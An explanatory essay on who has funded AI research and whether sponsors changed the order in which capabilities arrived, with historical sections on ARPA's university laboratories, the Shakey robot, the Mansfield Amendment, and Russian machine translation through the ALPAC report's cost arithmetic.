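# Who pays for work toward general AI, and how the money affects which capabilities come first

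## How money can decide what AI learns to do first

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is expensive, and since the 1950s someone other than the researchers has nearly always paid for it. The United States Department of Defense was arguably the field's first major investor, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), and it requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. Companies with another profitable business, investors hoping for a return and customers who buy AI products have also paid.

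These payers often wanted something narrower than the researchers did. A long-standing aim of the field is general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, rather than a single task such as chess. A sponsor usually has a particular application in mind, such as translation, logistics planning or programming.

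That mismatch raises two questions. Can a particular application pay for work toward general AI? And does the payer change the capability order, the order in which AI systems become able to do different kinds of tasks? The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. Sales of translation software might support a laboratory for decades without changing the order, while a small grant at the right moment might bring one ability forward by years even if it covered less than a tenth of the research around it. The question about order is much harder to answer because it depends on what would have come first if somebody else had paid, which nobody observed.

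### Kinds of money

Open-ended funding lets researchers choose their own problems, while earmarked funding is tied to a named application, milestone or test. Some evidence suggests that this difference affects results. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu cites a comparison by Howell and colleagues in which traditional Defense Department research contracts became less effective over time, while contracts offering more open-ended support produced more successful innovations. The comparison concerns how often research succeeds and doesn't show whether the type of funding affects which capabilities come first.

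Procurement, unlike a research grant, is a government's purchase of products or services, and the government generally expects them to work. A cross-subsidy funds AI research with profits from a different business, such as advertising. Investors put capital into a company in the hope of later profit, so that money can arrive years before there is anything to sell, while revenue from customers arrives only once a product exists.

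One payer can supply several of these at once. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and also sell it computing power and resell its models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes.

### Five ways money can act

Sponsors influence what AI learns first most directly by choosing which proposals to fund, and researchers write the proposals they expect to win. Widder and colleagues examined 7,187 Defense Department documents calling for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and found that even programmes labelled basic research steered researchers toward the department's aims. In one fellowship call, the department advertises "blue sky" work and then asks that it relate to long-term national security needs. Researchers also influenced officials, who took their ideas of what was possible from the laboratories. The calls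 show what the department hoped for, but not whether any capability arrived earlier as a result.

A sponsor can also set the test of success and let researchers choose their methods. In a common task evaluation, all funded teams work on the same data and are scored by the same automatic measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, with making such contests the norm from the late 1980s, and so with moving AI from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete learning problems. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers who work on language processing. Some blamed the emphasis on scores for holding back neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) until 2011. Others thought measurement had rid the field of elegant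 methods that didn't work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports what looks like the reverse complaint from Koch and Peterson, that tests of accuracy suited neural networks, whose scores rise reliably with scale, and crowded out the alternatives. Both complaints could be right, because a test rewards whichever method can raise the score soon, and that method changed when computers and datasets grew.

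Money spent for other purposes has sometimes advanced AI. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, by the 1980s. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* recounts that machines became much better at recognising objects in images only around 2012 and 2013, once researchers ran those networks on graphics chips. Video-game players had paid for the chips. Data can also come from unrelated activity, as when people filled the web with text for their own reasons and AI developers later used it for training.

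Customers influence AI development in two ways, by bringing in revenue and by showing where a product fails when they use it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that customers' needs "help guide research and capacity" while revenue from growing use pays for the next generation of models. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes the same cycle. Both are the company's accounts of its own strategy, and Friar names no capability that came earlier because customers asked for it. The most likely example is coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help.

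Finally, a sponsor can withdraw funding. Sam Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, recounts how British and American government funding for AI began to shrink by the late 1960s, at least partly because projects had missed ambitious goals. Researchers call such periods AI winters. A cut changes which capabilities come first only if some lines of research lose more than others. If every line loses half its budget, all the capabilities come later but in much the same order. Even when a cut is uneven, its effect can be hard to separate from other causes. Neural networks lost most of their following by the end of the 1960s, but they had also reached the limits of the computers of the day.

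### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has $1 billion and is considering two capabilities. Capability A costs $1 billion to build and returns $2 billion a year. Capability B costs $3 billion and returns $10 billion a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the laboratory can take on one project a year and that a new product earns its full annual return by the end of the year it is built.

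B is the better investment, returning $3.33 a year for each dollar spent, against $2 for A. But the laboratory can't afford B, and if it waits with no other income it never will, so it builds A first. It has $2 billion at the end of the first year and, if it saves everything, $4 billion at the end of the second. At the start of the third year it spends $3 billion of A's earnings on B, and by the end of that year it has $13 billion.

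If investors instead lend the laboratory $2 billion for a year at 10 percent interest, it builds B immediately, collects $10 billion, and repays $2.2 billion. It spends $1 billion of the remainder on A at the start of the second year and has $30.8 billion at the end of the third. The loan reverses the order in which the laboratory builds A and B, although the science is the same.

The reversal depends on what the lenders believe about B. Suppose they think B has a one-in-five chance of working and expect nothing back if it fails. To break even on average, they must demand $10 billion if B succeeds, which is all of its first-year return. Most laboratories offered those terms would go back to A. So a change in investors' confidence can change whether A or B comes first, even if customers want the same things and the problems are just as hard.

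The example is also slightly too favorable to A, because it assumes that the laboratory will save its earnings for a year, when A's customers will probably be asking for a better A. It also assumes that building A teaches the team nothing useful for B. If the lessons from A cut the cost of B to $2 billion, the laboratory could build B a year sooner. A real application can do much more to advance work toward general AI if it provides such lessons as well as money.

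### Three rival positions

#### Demand directs invention

Economists who study directed technical change ask which inventions people make, as well as how many. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, described two forces. The price effect encourages inventions that help scarce inputs, such as some skilled labour, because their output sells at a high price. The market size effect encourages inventions that work with abundant inputs, because more people can use them. The strength of each force depends on how easily one input can replace another. Applied to AI, the theory implies that programming should attract invention if programmers are expensive, and also if there are many of them.

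Acemoglu's later model makes the mechanism explicit. Scientists divide themselves between two technologies, and the number of new inventions in each is

N = η × S^(1/(1 − δ))

where S is the number of scientists working on that technology, η is how productive a scientist is there, and δ, which runs from zero up to but not including one, measures how much a crowd of scientists in one field raises everyone's output. With δ at zero, twice the scientists make twice the inventions. With δ at one half, they make four times as many. When the model runs over time, this becomes path dependence: past advances in a field make further advances in the same field easier. An early sponsor could then go on influencing the capability order long after its money had stopped.

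The evidence behind the model comes from factory automation, medical research and car engines. Acemoglu offers only a possible illustration from AI, and it concerns prestige more than sales. He suggests that many researchers most admire systems that match human performance, which gives them a reason to replace people's labour rather than build tools that complement it. If he is right, a payer has to compete with what researchers already want to do.

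#### Technical difficulty sets the order

Acemoglu's equation also accounts for difficulty, through η. If scientists working on household robots make almost no progress while those working on translation make steady progress, translation may come first even if the market for robots is enormous. The dispute is over how much η explains the order in which capabilities arrive.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They wrote their essay, *The future of AI is already written*, for Mechanize, a company that favours automating all jobs. Their evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Isolated societies also arrive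 at similar inventions. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero. The essay also infers from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years later.

This is good evidence that inventions depend on their prerequisites, but weaker evidence that payers don't matter. Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies with the same demand for cheap aluminium. The Aztecs had the concept of zero and great cities but no iron tools or wheeled carts, so their inventions didn't follow the Eurasian order. Nvidia's revenue came from customers' purchases, and the date would have been different if they had bought fewer chips.

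Barnett and colleagues count demand, in the form of "unavoidable economic incentives", among the things that fix technology's path, but they deny that a particular sponsor's choices make a lasting difference. The Cosmos Institute replies that people have steered technology before, and gives renewable energy as an example. Barnett and colleagues also concede that bans and other barriers can delay a technology. If one technology is delayed and a related one isn't, the order in which they arrive can change, even if both arrive in the end.

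One argument that difficulty decides what AI learns first comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. "AI as Normal Technology" objects that nobody has tested this across a fair sample of tasks. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hopeless for both, and the tasks that remain make the pattern look like a law. On this account, the paradox describes what the field finds worth working on, and money is one influence on that choice.

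#### General models gain many abilities together

Large general models cast doubt on an assumption both positions share, that people build capabilities one at a time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and found that a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Friar draws the commercial conclusion that one investment in model research supports many products. If so, money mainly affects how fast capabilities improve, and a company that sells programming would end up with much the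 same model as one that sells tutoring.

The correlations overstate the case somewhat, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on any set of tests will correlate if they span those years. The correlations could also arise in more than one way. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on all sorts of tasks, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each of them because customers demand them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world, but in the contingent one someone has to pay for every gain separately, and whoever pays can choose which comes first.

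Epoch AI found weak evidence that a model's strengths depend on what its developer chooses to work on. Its analysis of benchmark scores showed a second, much weaker dimension. Models high on this dimension were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest were all versions of Claude. That fits Anthropic's known focus on coding, but the dimension was only borderline significant.

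Faster AI progress may not always come from spending more on training compute. In November 2026 AP reported on a review of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it was confident that growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, but warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Such tasks supply verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a machine can check, so AI could learn to do them early whoever was paying.

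### Questions for each case

Historical cases can help to separate these positions if we compare, in each case, what the sponsor asked for with what the researchers then built. Contracts, calls for proposals and budgets are better evidence of what the sponsor asked for than memoirs, because people tend to remember having wanted whatever succeeded. If a sponsor earmarked money for one application and the laboratory quietly worked on another, the earmark had less influence than it appears to have on paper.

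A line of research depended on money if it stopped when its sponsor left and resumed when a new one arrived. If it continued at the same speed with less funding, something else was sustaining it.

The closest thing to an experiment is to compare what differently funded groups built, and in what order. If a defence contractor, an advertising company and a start-up funded by subscriptions all reached the same abilities in the same order, that would suggest that difficulty shaped the order, or that general models improve at everything together. Different orders would suggest that demand shaped them. But such groups read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so they may also follow the same order because they copied whoever went first.

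## American defence money for university AI laboratories, 1956–1974

### A private start

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on thinking machines. The foundation's officials had doubts and pressed him to widen the list of participants, but they granted $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), two companies also did a great deal to get the field started. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the main creator of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM signed the proposal with McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and the companies paid their own researchers to attend the workshop in 1956. The foundation would probably have given McCarthy much less attention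 without Shannon's name on the proposal.

IBM at first seemed the natural long-term sponsor of AI research. It welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories after the workshop, and Rochester, who had designed one of its first computers, spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helping with McCarthy's early work. But around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI. The company's researchers continued to work on checkers and chess. If IBM had remained the main funder of AI, games would probably have taken up more of the field's first decade.

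The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that AI depended on so few sponsors because researchers needed large, expensive computers and for decades produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential. In the 1950s, sponsors willing to pay on those terms were usually military.

The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote it with the programmer Clifford Shaw at RAND, a think tank the Air Force had set up, and had it working by the summer of 1956. The program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Trying every possible chain of inferences would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save time but sometimes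 fail.

Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, first ran in 1957 and could handle several kinds of puzzle. It compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't yet apply that operation, it made applying it a new goal and started again. The procedure wasn't specific to logic or any other subject, so the program was an early attempt at general AI.

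Proofs that mathematicians had found decades earlier had no obvious use for the Air Force, but they were useful to Simon, who studied how people make decisions. His business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology was trying to turn management into a quantitative science, with money from the Ford Foundation, the Air Force and the Navy. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they helped to supervise six mathematics students.

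### How ARPA's office worked

These small projects became a large programme after 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office grew out of a programme that ARPA had begun a year earlier, partly because the Air Force had a surplus computer and a contractor without enough work.

Its first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, told the department that AI was a key to advanced command and control, the systems through which commanders gather information and direct their forces. He later recalled that he had really been running a programme in interactive computing. He believed that command and control depended on it, but the people who worked in that field did not. He looked for the best academic computing centres and offered three or four of them large contracts, with many smaller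 ones elsewhere.

The large contracts went to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where McCarthy had moved in 1963, and a little later to the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Project MAC at MIT, whose main purpose was to let many people use one computer at once, received $2.3 million a year. It spent about a third of that on AI, roughly $770,000 a year or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant, with few specific objectives.

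According to Haigh, ARPA awarded this money without formal competitive review and without requiring specific deliverables from the laboratories. By 1966 the office at the Pentagon consisted of a director and his secretary, with $19 million to spend. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA. He sent MIT a great deal of money, returned there to run Project MAC, and then went back to ARPA for a second term as director.

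This funding was almost entirely open-ended. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, write that for the first 10 to 15 years researchers could work "essentially unfettered by immediate applications". They take the phrase almost word for word from the National Research Council, so the two sources count as one judgement. The Council based its history largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI laboratories, and used few of the funding agencies' own records. People who received such grants have reason to remember them as free of conditions. But the lack of set objectives at Project MAC and what the laboratories built also suggest that the money came with few conditions.

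### What the researchers chose to build

Licklider and his immediate successors funded work on problem solving, theorem proving, language, pattern recognition, graphics and "intelligent automata". The laboratories made their first clear progress on proofs and puzzles, and put more effort into planning, language and vision as the 1960s went on.

McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon all preferred what is now called symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. This theory of intelligence favoured work on proving theorems before work on interpreting images. A symbolic program can work directly on a theorem, which already consists of symbols, but it can't reason about a photograph until something has turned the grid of brightness values into statements such as "there is a box by the door".

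McCarthy's programming language, Lisp, which he began in 1958, made this style of work much easier. It stores everything as lists, which can contain other lists. The formula "A and either B or C" becomes

(and A (or B C))

and a program can take the formula apart, replace one piece and put it together again. Lisp programs are themselves lists, so one program can inspect or write another. Researchers could use the same language for proofs, plans and English sentences. No weapon required it, although it later influenced languages that programmers used far outside AI, including Java.

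An officer choosing projects for an air-defence centre would more likely have started with noisy radar signals and conflicting reports than with proofs and puzzles. The order in which early capabilities came therefore fits the researchers' interests better than the sponsor's. Technical difficulty could also explain it, because computers were small and proofs and puzzles needed much less data than images did. The two explanations are hard to separate, since researchers who had wanted to begin with vision might have had little to show after ten years.

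The DENDRAL project offers a partial comparison because its first sponsor was the space agency NASA, not the military. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began it at Stanford in 1965 with a grant from NASA, which expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. The program worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from laboratory measurements. It needed detailed rules from chemists, whereas the General Problem Solver needed almost no knowledge of any subject. NASA's interest in chemical analysis may have led to this kind of program being built sooner, but Feigenbaum and Lederberg also wanted to mechanise scientific reasoning for its own sake, and ARPA later funded the project.

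### Shakey

The robot Shakey is the best example for comparing what ARPA wanted with what it got. In 1966 one of the agency's long-term goals was to develop automatons that could gather, process and transmit battlefield information (Brachman, Gunning and Burke 2020, *DARPA's Impact on AI*). The shorter-term goal was a mobile machine that could carry out nontrivial tasks in a real environment. SRI took on the work. Its AI group had grown out of an interest in "learning machines", as Nilsson (1984) recalls in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, but Shakey relied mainly on explicit reasoning.

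Shakey was a wheeled cabinet with a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors, and it shook when it stopped. It could move around a few rooms joined by corridors, roll up ramps, push boxes and operate light switches. Its software had three layers. The lowest ran the motors and collected readings from the sensors, the middle combined these into actions such as going to a place or pushing an object, and the top made plans.

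The planner, STRIPS, started from the goal and worked backwards. For example, to push a box off a platform, Shakey had to be on the platform, and to get there it had to roll up a ramp. If another object blocked the ramp, the robot had to push that object away first. STRIPS described each action by the conditions that had to hold before it and the changes it would make, and linked actions together until the first one was possible in the room's current state. A typical plan had six steps. The program could also store a successful plan and reuse it as a single action.

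To choose a route, SRI's researchers invented an algorithm called A*. For each point n that the robot might pass through, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the destination. The algorithm always explores the point with the lowest f next. As long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, the route it finds is the cheapest. If Shakey has come 4 metres to one doorway and the destination is 10 metres away in a straight line, f is 14. A doorway only 3 metres from the start but 15 from the destination scores 18, so the search tries the first doorway before it spends time on the second.

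Around 1970 SRI added a program that translated simple English commands into logical statements for the planner. Shakey therefore combined vision, language, planning and movement years before any of them worked well alone. But it looked only for the information its current task required, in a place its builders had arranged for it.

Shakey was a considerable success when measured against the short-term goal, but it could not have been used on a battlefield. Funding ended in 1972. Brachman and colleagues, writing from experience inside the agency, say that it remained interested in the reasoning problems but not in the robot hardware. The National Research Council similarly attributes much of the criticism that SRI's AI programme then received to changed expectations at the agency.

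### Tighter conditions

Expectations had begun to change before Congress intervened. ARPA's director later testified that in late 1967 and early 1968 he and his deputy had reviewed every project and tried to shift the agency towards research of high military significance. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of the computing office and gave AI its own formal programme, with subprogrammes and a line in the budget. Officials now had to defend AI spending separately, so they asked the laboratories for interim reports and more tangible results.

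Many histories treat the Mansfield Amendment, Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), as the turning point. It barred the Defense Department from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, amid concern about the military's influence over university science. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, said that the department had spent $400 million in the past year on research and development unconnected with its mission, as Physics Today reported in February 1970.

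Taken literally, the clause could have ended most of ARPA's AI work. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) predicted that it would do no such thing to Harvard's defence grants, although most of that money paid for "pure research". The prediction was a good one for the department as a whole. In 1970 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined how officials had applied the clause. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* contains these results:

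| Part of the department | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 |

About half of the disqualified projects had money from the 1970 budget, and together they accounted for $8.8 million, roughly 2 percent of that year's research funds. They included a study of how diet could prevent tooth decay, and several in pure mathematics. The department gave its reviewers no common standard. The Navy had a category for projects that failed as described but would pass if someone reworded the title or the statement of aims.

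All of ARPA's projects passed the Section 203 review, but GAO had doubts about that result. One project was a plan to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural scientists, which the auditors thought might suit the civilian National Science Foundation better. The Air Force told Physics Today that the doubtful projects were worth far less than the budget cuts it already had to make, and that it had used Section 203 mainly to decide where to make those cuts. Congress's act the next year required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" in its rule on contractors' own research.

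The 2 percent figure understates the effect, though, because the department paid for projects in instalments. The Air Force projects that lost 1970 money had already received nearly five times that amount and might have continued for many more years. ARPA also had to record the military relevance of every project in writing. According to Nilsson (2013), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, its managers softened the effect of this requirement until about the mid-1970s by describing computer research in terms of its applications. Some of the relevance therefore lay in how the work was described, but a laboratory that has promised an application may later have to produce it.

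Pressure also came from Britain in 1973, when the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill published a survey of AI for the Science Research Council. Haigh says it was commissioned to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of practical automation and computer models of the brain, but he opposed ambitious attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of work on robots.

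The Pentagon set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill's report. The panel's findings reached George Heilmeier, a senior research official who later became DARPA's director. He pressed for clear military uses, and the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* calls his tenure the first prominent case of the agency taking a narrow view of military usefulness. The sociologist James Fleck thought the two reviews had moved money from robotics to mission-oriented work, but Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, said Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States. The report can't have ended Shakey, whose funding had stopped the year before, but it may have made a successor harder to start.

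Robot hardware lost the most money, which hurt SRI because it had committed so heavily to robots. Work with a specific practical use did better. From 1971 Roberts earmarked $3 million a year for speech understanding, with a target vocabulary. SRI started work on a computer-based consultant to advise maintenance technicians. The design included a vision component, a planner and a program for understanding language, so ARPA was paying for much the same abilities as before, but without a mobile robot. ARPA also cancelled that project before SRI had finished it.

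DARPA had no major mobile robot programme again until 1984, when it paid for a driverless army vehicle. The work stopped and restarted with the funding, which is the best evidence from these years that a sponsor changed the order in which capabilities were developed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because computers improved enormously during the twelve-year gap, and a second Shakey in 1974 would have faced most of the problems that had limited the first.

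Cuts to AI funding as a whole were milder than the phrase "AI winter" suggests. According to Sam Work's history, American government funding was shrinking by the late 1960s, but the National Research Council found that ARPA's money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie did not fall much after 1969, even as its conditions became stricter. Haigh points out that the main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a poor measure of research budgets, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

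### Did the military shape symbolic AI?

From the 1960s ARPA provided most American support for AI research, according to the National Research Council. Historians disagree about the effects of that funding. Jonnie Penn objects to the affectionate label "good old-fashioned AI" for symbolic work, because he thinks it hides the work's military origins and makes the work look apolitical. Yarden Katz goes further in *Artificial Whiteness*. He sees the field's changes of technique as distractions from its constant service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. In an earlier book, *The Closed World*, Paul Edwards argues that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing.

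Haigh replies that AI was not exceptional in taking military money. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, when IBM earned more from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers. AI cost very little compared with air defence and missile guidance. Haigh prefers to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small share of Cold War money to pursue their own obsessions. He cites the computer scientist Philip Agre's remark that if AI served the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master", and Minsky's view that defence money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

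The 80 percent figure is evidence against the claim that AI was peculiarly military. It doesn't show that the money had no influence, since a sponsor that pays for most of a country's research could influence all of it. Minsky was also defending his own source of income. But Penn and Katz are mainly concerned with whose purposes the field served, and a program can serve a sponsor's purposes even if the sponsor didn't decide which abilities it would have. For the order in which capabilities developed, it is more useful to know that the Navy also funded the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptrons, the most important of the early neural networks. Military agencies paid for both symbolic programs and their main rival, so military money alone can't explain why the symbolic approach came to dominate.

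ARPA's choice of people may explain more about which capabilities came first. The agency let the laboratories choose their own problems, but it gave most of its AI money to a handful of them. The founders of the three leading ones, McCarthy, Minsky, and Newell and Simon, all favoured symbols over neural networks. If Licklider had made Rosenblatt's laboratory one of his large centres, on the same terms and with no requirement to work on weapons, research on learning from examples would have had far more money and better computers in the 1960s. Those computers might still have been too slow for the research to achieve much.

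## Russian translation and speech recognition, 1954–2000

While ARPA's favoured laboratories chose most of their own problems, other parts of the American government wanted computers that could translate Russian. Later ARPA asked for a machine that could understand speech. Both tasks require a computer to handle ordinary language, so they are closer to general AI than most things a military sponsor might order. In both cases the government paid for some years, stopped, and eventually resumed funding with a stricter way of judging results.

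### Why the agencies wanted Russian

Soviet scientists published a great deal after the Second World War, and few Americans could read it. According to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), a 1948 study found that a third of non-English scientific papers were in Russian, while only 17 American high schools taught the language in 1947. Bagnall, writing for intelligence officers in *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*, counted 87 Soviet scientific journals available in 1952 and 328 by the spring of 1956. Analysts searched them for research related to atomic energy, guided missiles and electronics. Translating everything, about 1.5 million pages a year, would have cost more than $6 million, and Bagnall doubted that anyone could have analysed the translations.

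Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested in 1949 that a computer might treat a Russian article as English written in a strange code. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) became interested two years later. In *Machine Translation*, a statement to Congress on the agency's behalf, Borel (1960) explained that the CIA had always wanted a usable product soon, even if its translations were far from perfect. People were already translating 53 million words of Russian science a year, but the agency expected the volume to outgrow the supply of competent translators. It also hoped that machines would translate faster and more consistently. In 1955 the Defense Department told the CIA that it had no money for the project but would be very interested once somebody proved that it worked.

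### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

Léon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran a language institute at Georgetown University. He decided that machine translation needed a public demonstration and persuaded Thomas J. Watson of IBM, whom he knew, to collaborate. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

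John Hutchins's *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004) reconstructs how the program worked. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents, and six rules chose between the equivalents and arranged the words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the ending that followed. The code on the ending *-a* selected "angle", and the code on *-ya* selected "coal". Another rule swapped two neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general".

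The rules used only adjacent items. None of the sixty or so sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and the dictionary stored some verb forms whole, such as "is determined", so that the program didn't have to work them out. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry, but the journalists preferred the twenty or so on other subjects, which depended on dictionary entries the team had written for the occasion. Dostert nevertheless predicted that machine translation would work in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that he thought scientific literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

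Hutchins doesn't consider the demonstration a fraud. The program ran, and with a larger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But he thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract money. That money took more than two years to arrive, and reports of Soviet interest seem to have helped. In June 1956 Georgetown received $100,000 through the National Science Foundation (NSF), including $65,000 from the CIA. The sponsors had funded the work on the basis of the 1954 program, but the new team studied its coding for a few months and then abandoned it because they didn't think the method worth extending.

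### What the money bought

By 1965 the US government had spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related research. The Defense Department supplied $11.9 million, most of it from the Air Force, while the NSF supplied $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, not counting what the CIA passed through the NSF. The total averaged about $2 million a year over a decade, between two and three times what MIT's Project MAC was spending on AI. Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that the true figure for translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because the official total included work that had little to do with translation and perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's grants went on developing computer equipment.

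The Air Force did get a working service. In the summer of 1964 its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio was translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by machine, but people had to correct the output before anyone would accept it. One unedited translation of an article on space biology contained the phrase "cages of different fabrics" where the Russian author meant cells of different tissues. Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric". Grammar rules can't distinguish the meanings, because they are all nouns, but any reader who knows the subject is biology chooses correctly without noticing. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, concluded that adequate translation would have to wait until a machine could understand the text.

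### ALPAC's arithmetic

The three sponsors asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. Two committee members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

*Language and Machines*, a 1966 report by a National Academy of Sciences committee, accepted two reasons for a government agency to support translation research. The field might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or the work might promise early savings or meet a practical need. The committee decided that sponsors had mostly paid for it on practical grounds, and judged the work on those grounds. This choice probably mattered more than any of the figures that followed. In the same years ARPA was paying for theorem provers and puzzle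 solvers, which would have done very badly if judged on early savings.

There was no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no request for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. A scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The machine was also expensive compared with people, even though the figure for it left out overheads and the cost of the equipment:

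| Source of the translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine, with human editing | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 |

Unedited machine output cost only $7.63, but it took longer to read. The committee calculated the saving per 1,000 words as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the hourly cost of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine's version and the human one. It used $21.60 for the human translation, $10 an hour for the reader, and reading times of 0.16 and 0.08 hours. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents for every reader, so the machine is cheaper for up to 17 readers and dearer from the 18th.

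The committee had a good case against machine translation, but its famous break-even number of readers was not the best part of it. The committee learned that one agency printed 175 copies of most translations, which on this formula meant a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words. But it counted every copy as a person who read the whole text, though elsewhere it worried about translations that nobody read. It also cited another test in which people read unedited machine output only 21 percent more slowly than a human translation, which would move the break-even point to at least 65 readers. However, the same people understood 25 to 29 percent less of the machine output, and the formula leaves out that difference.

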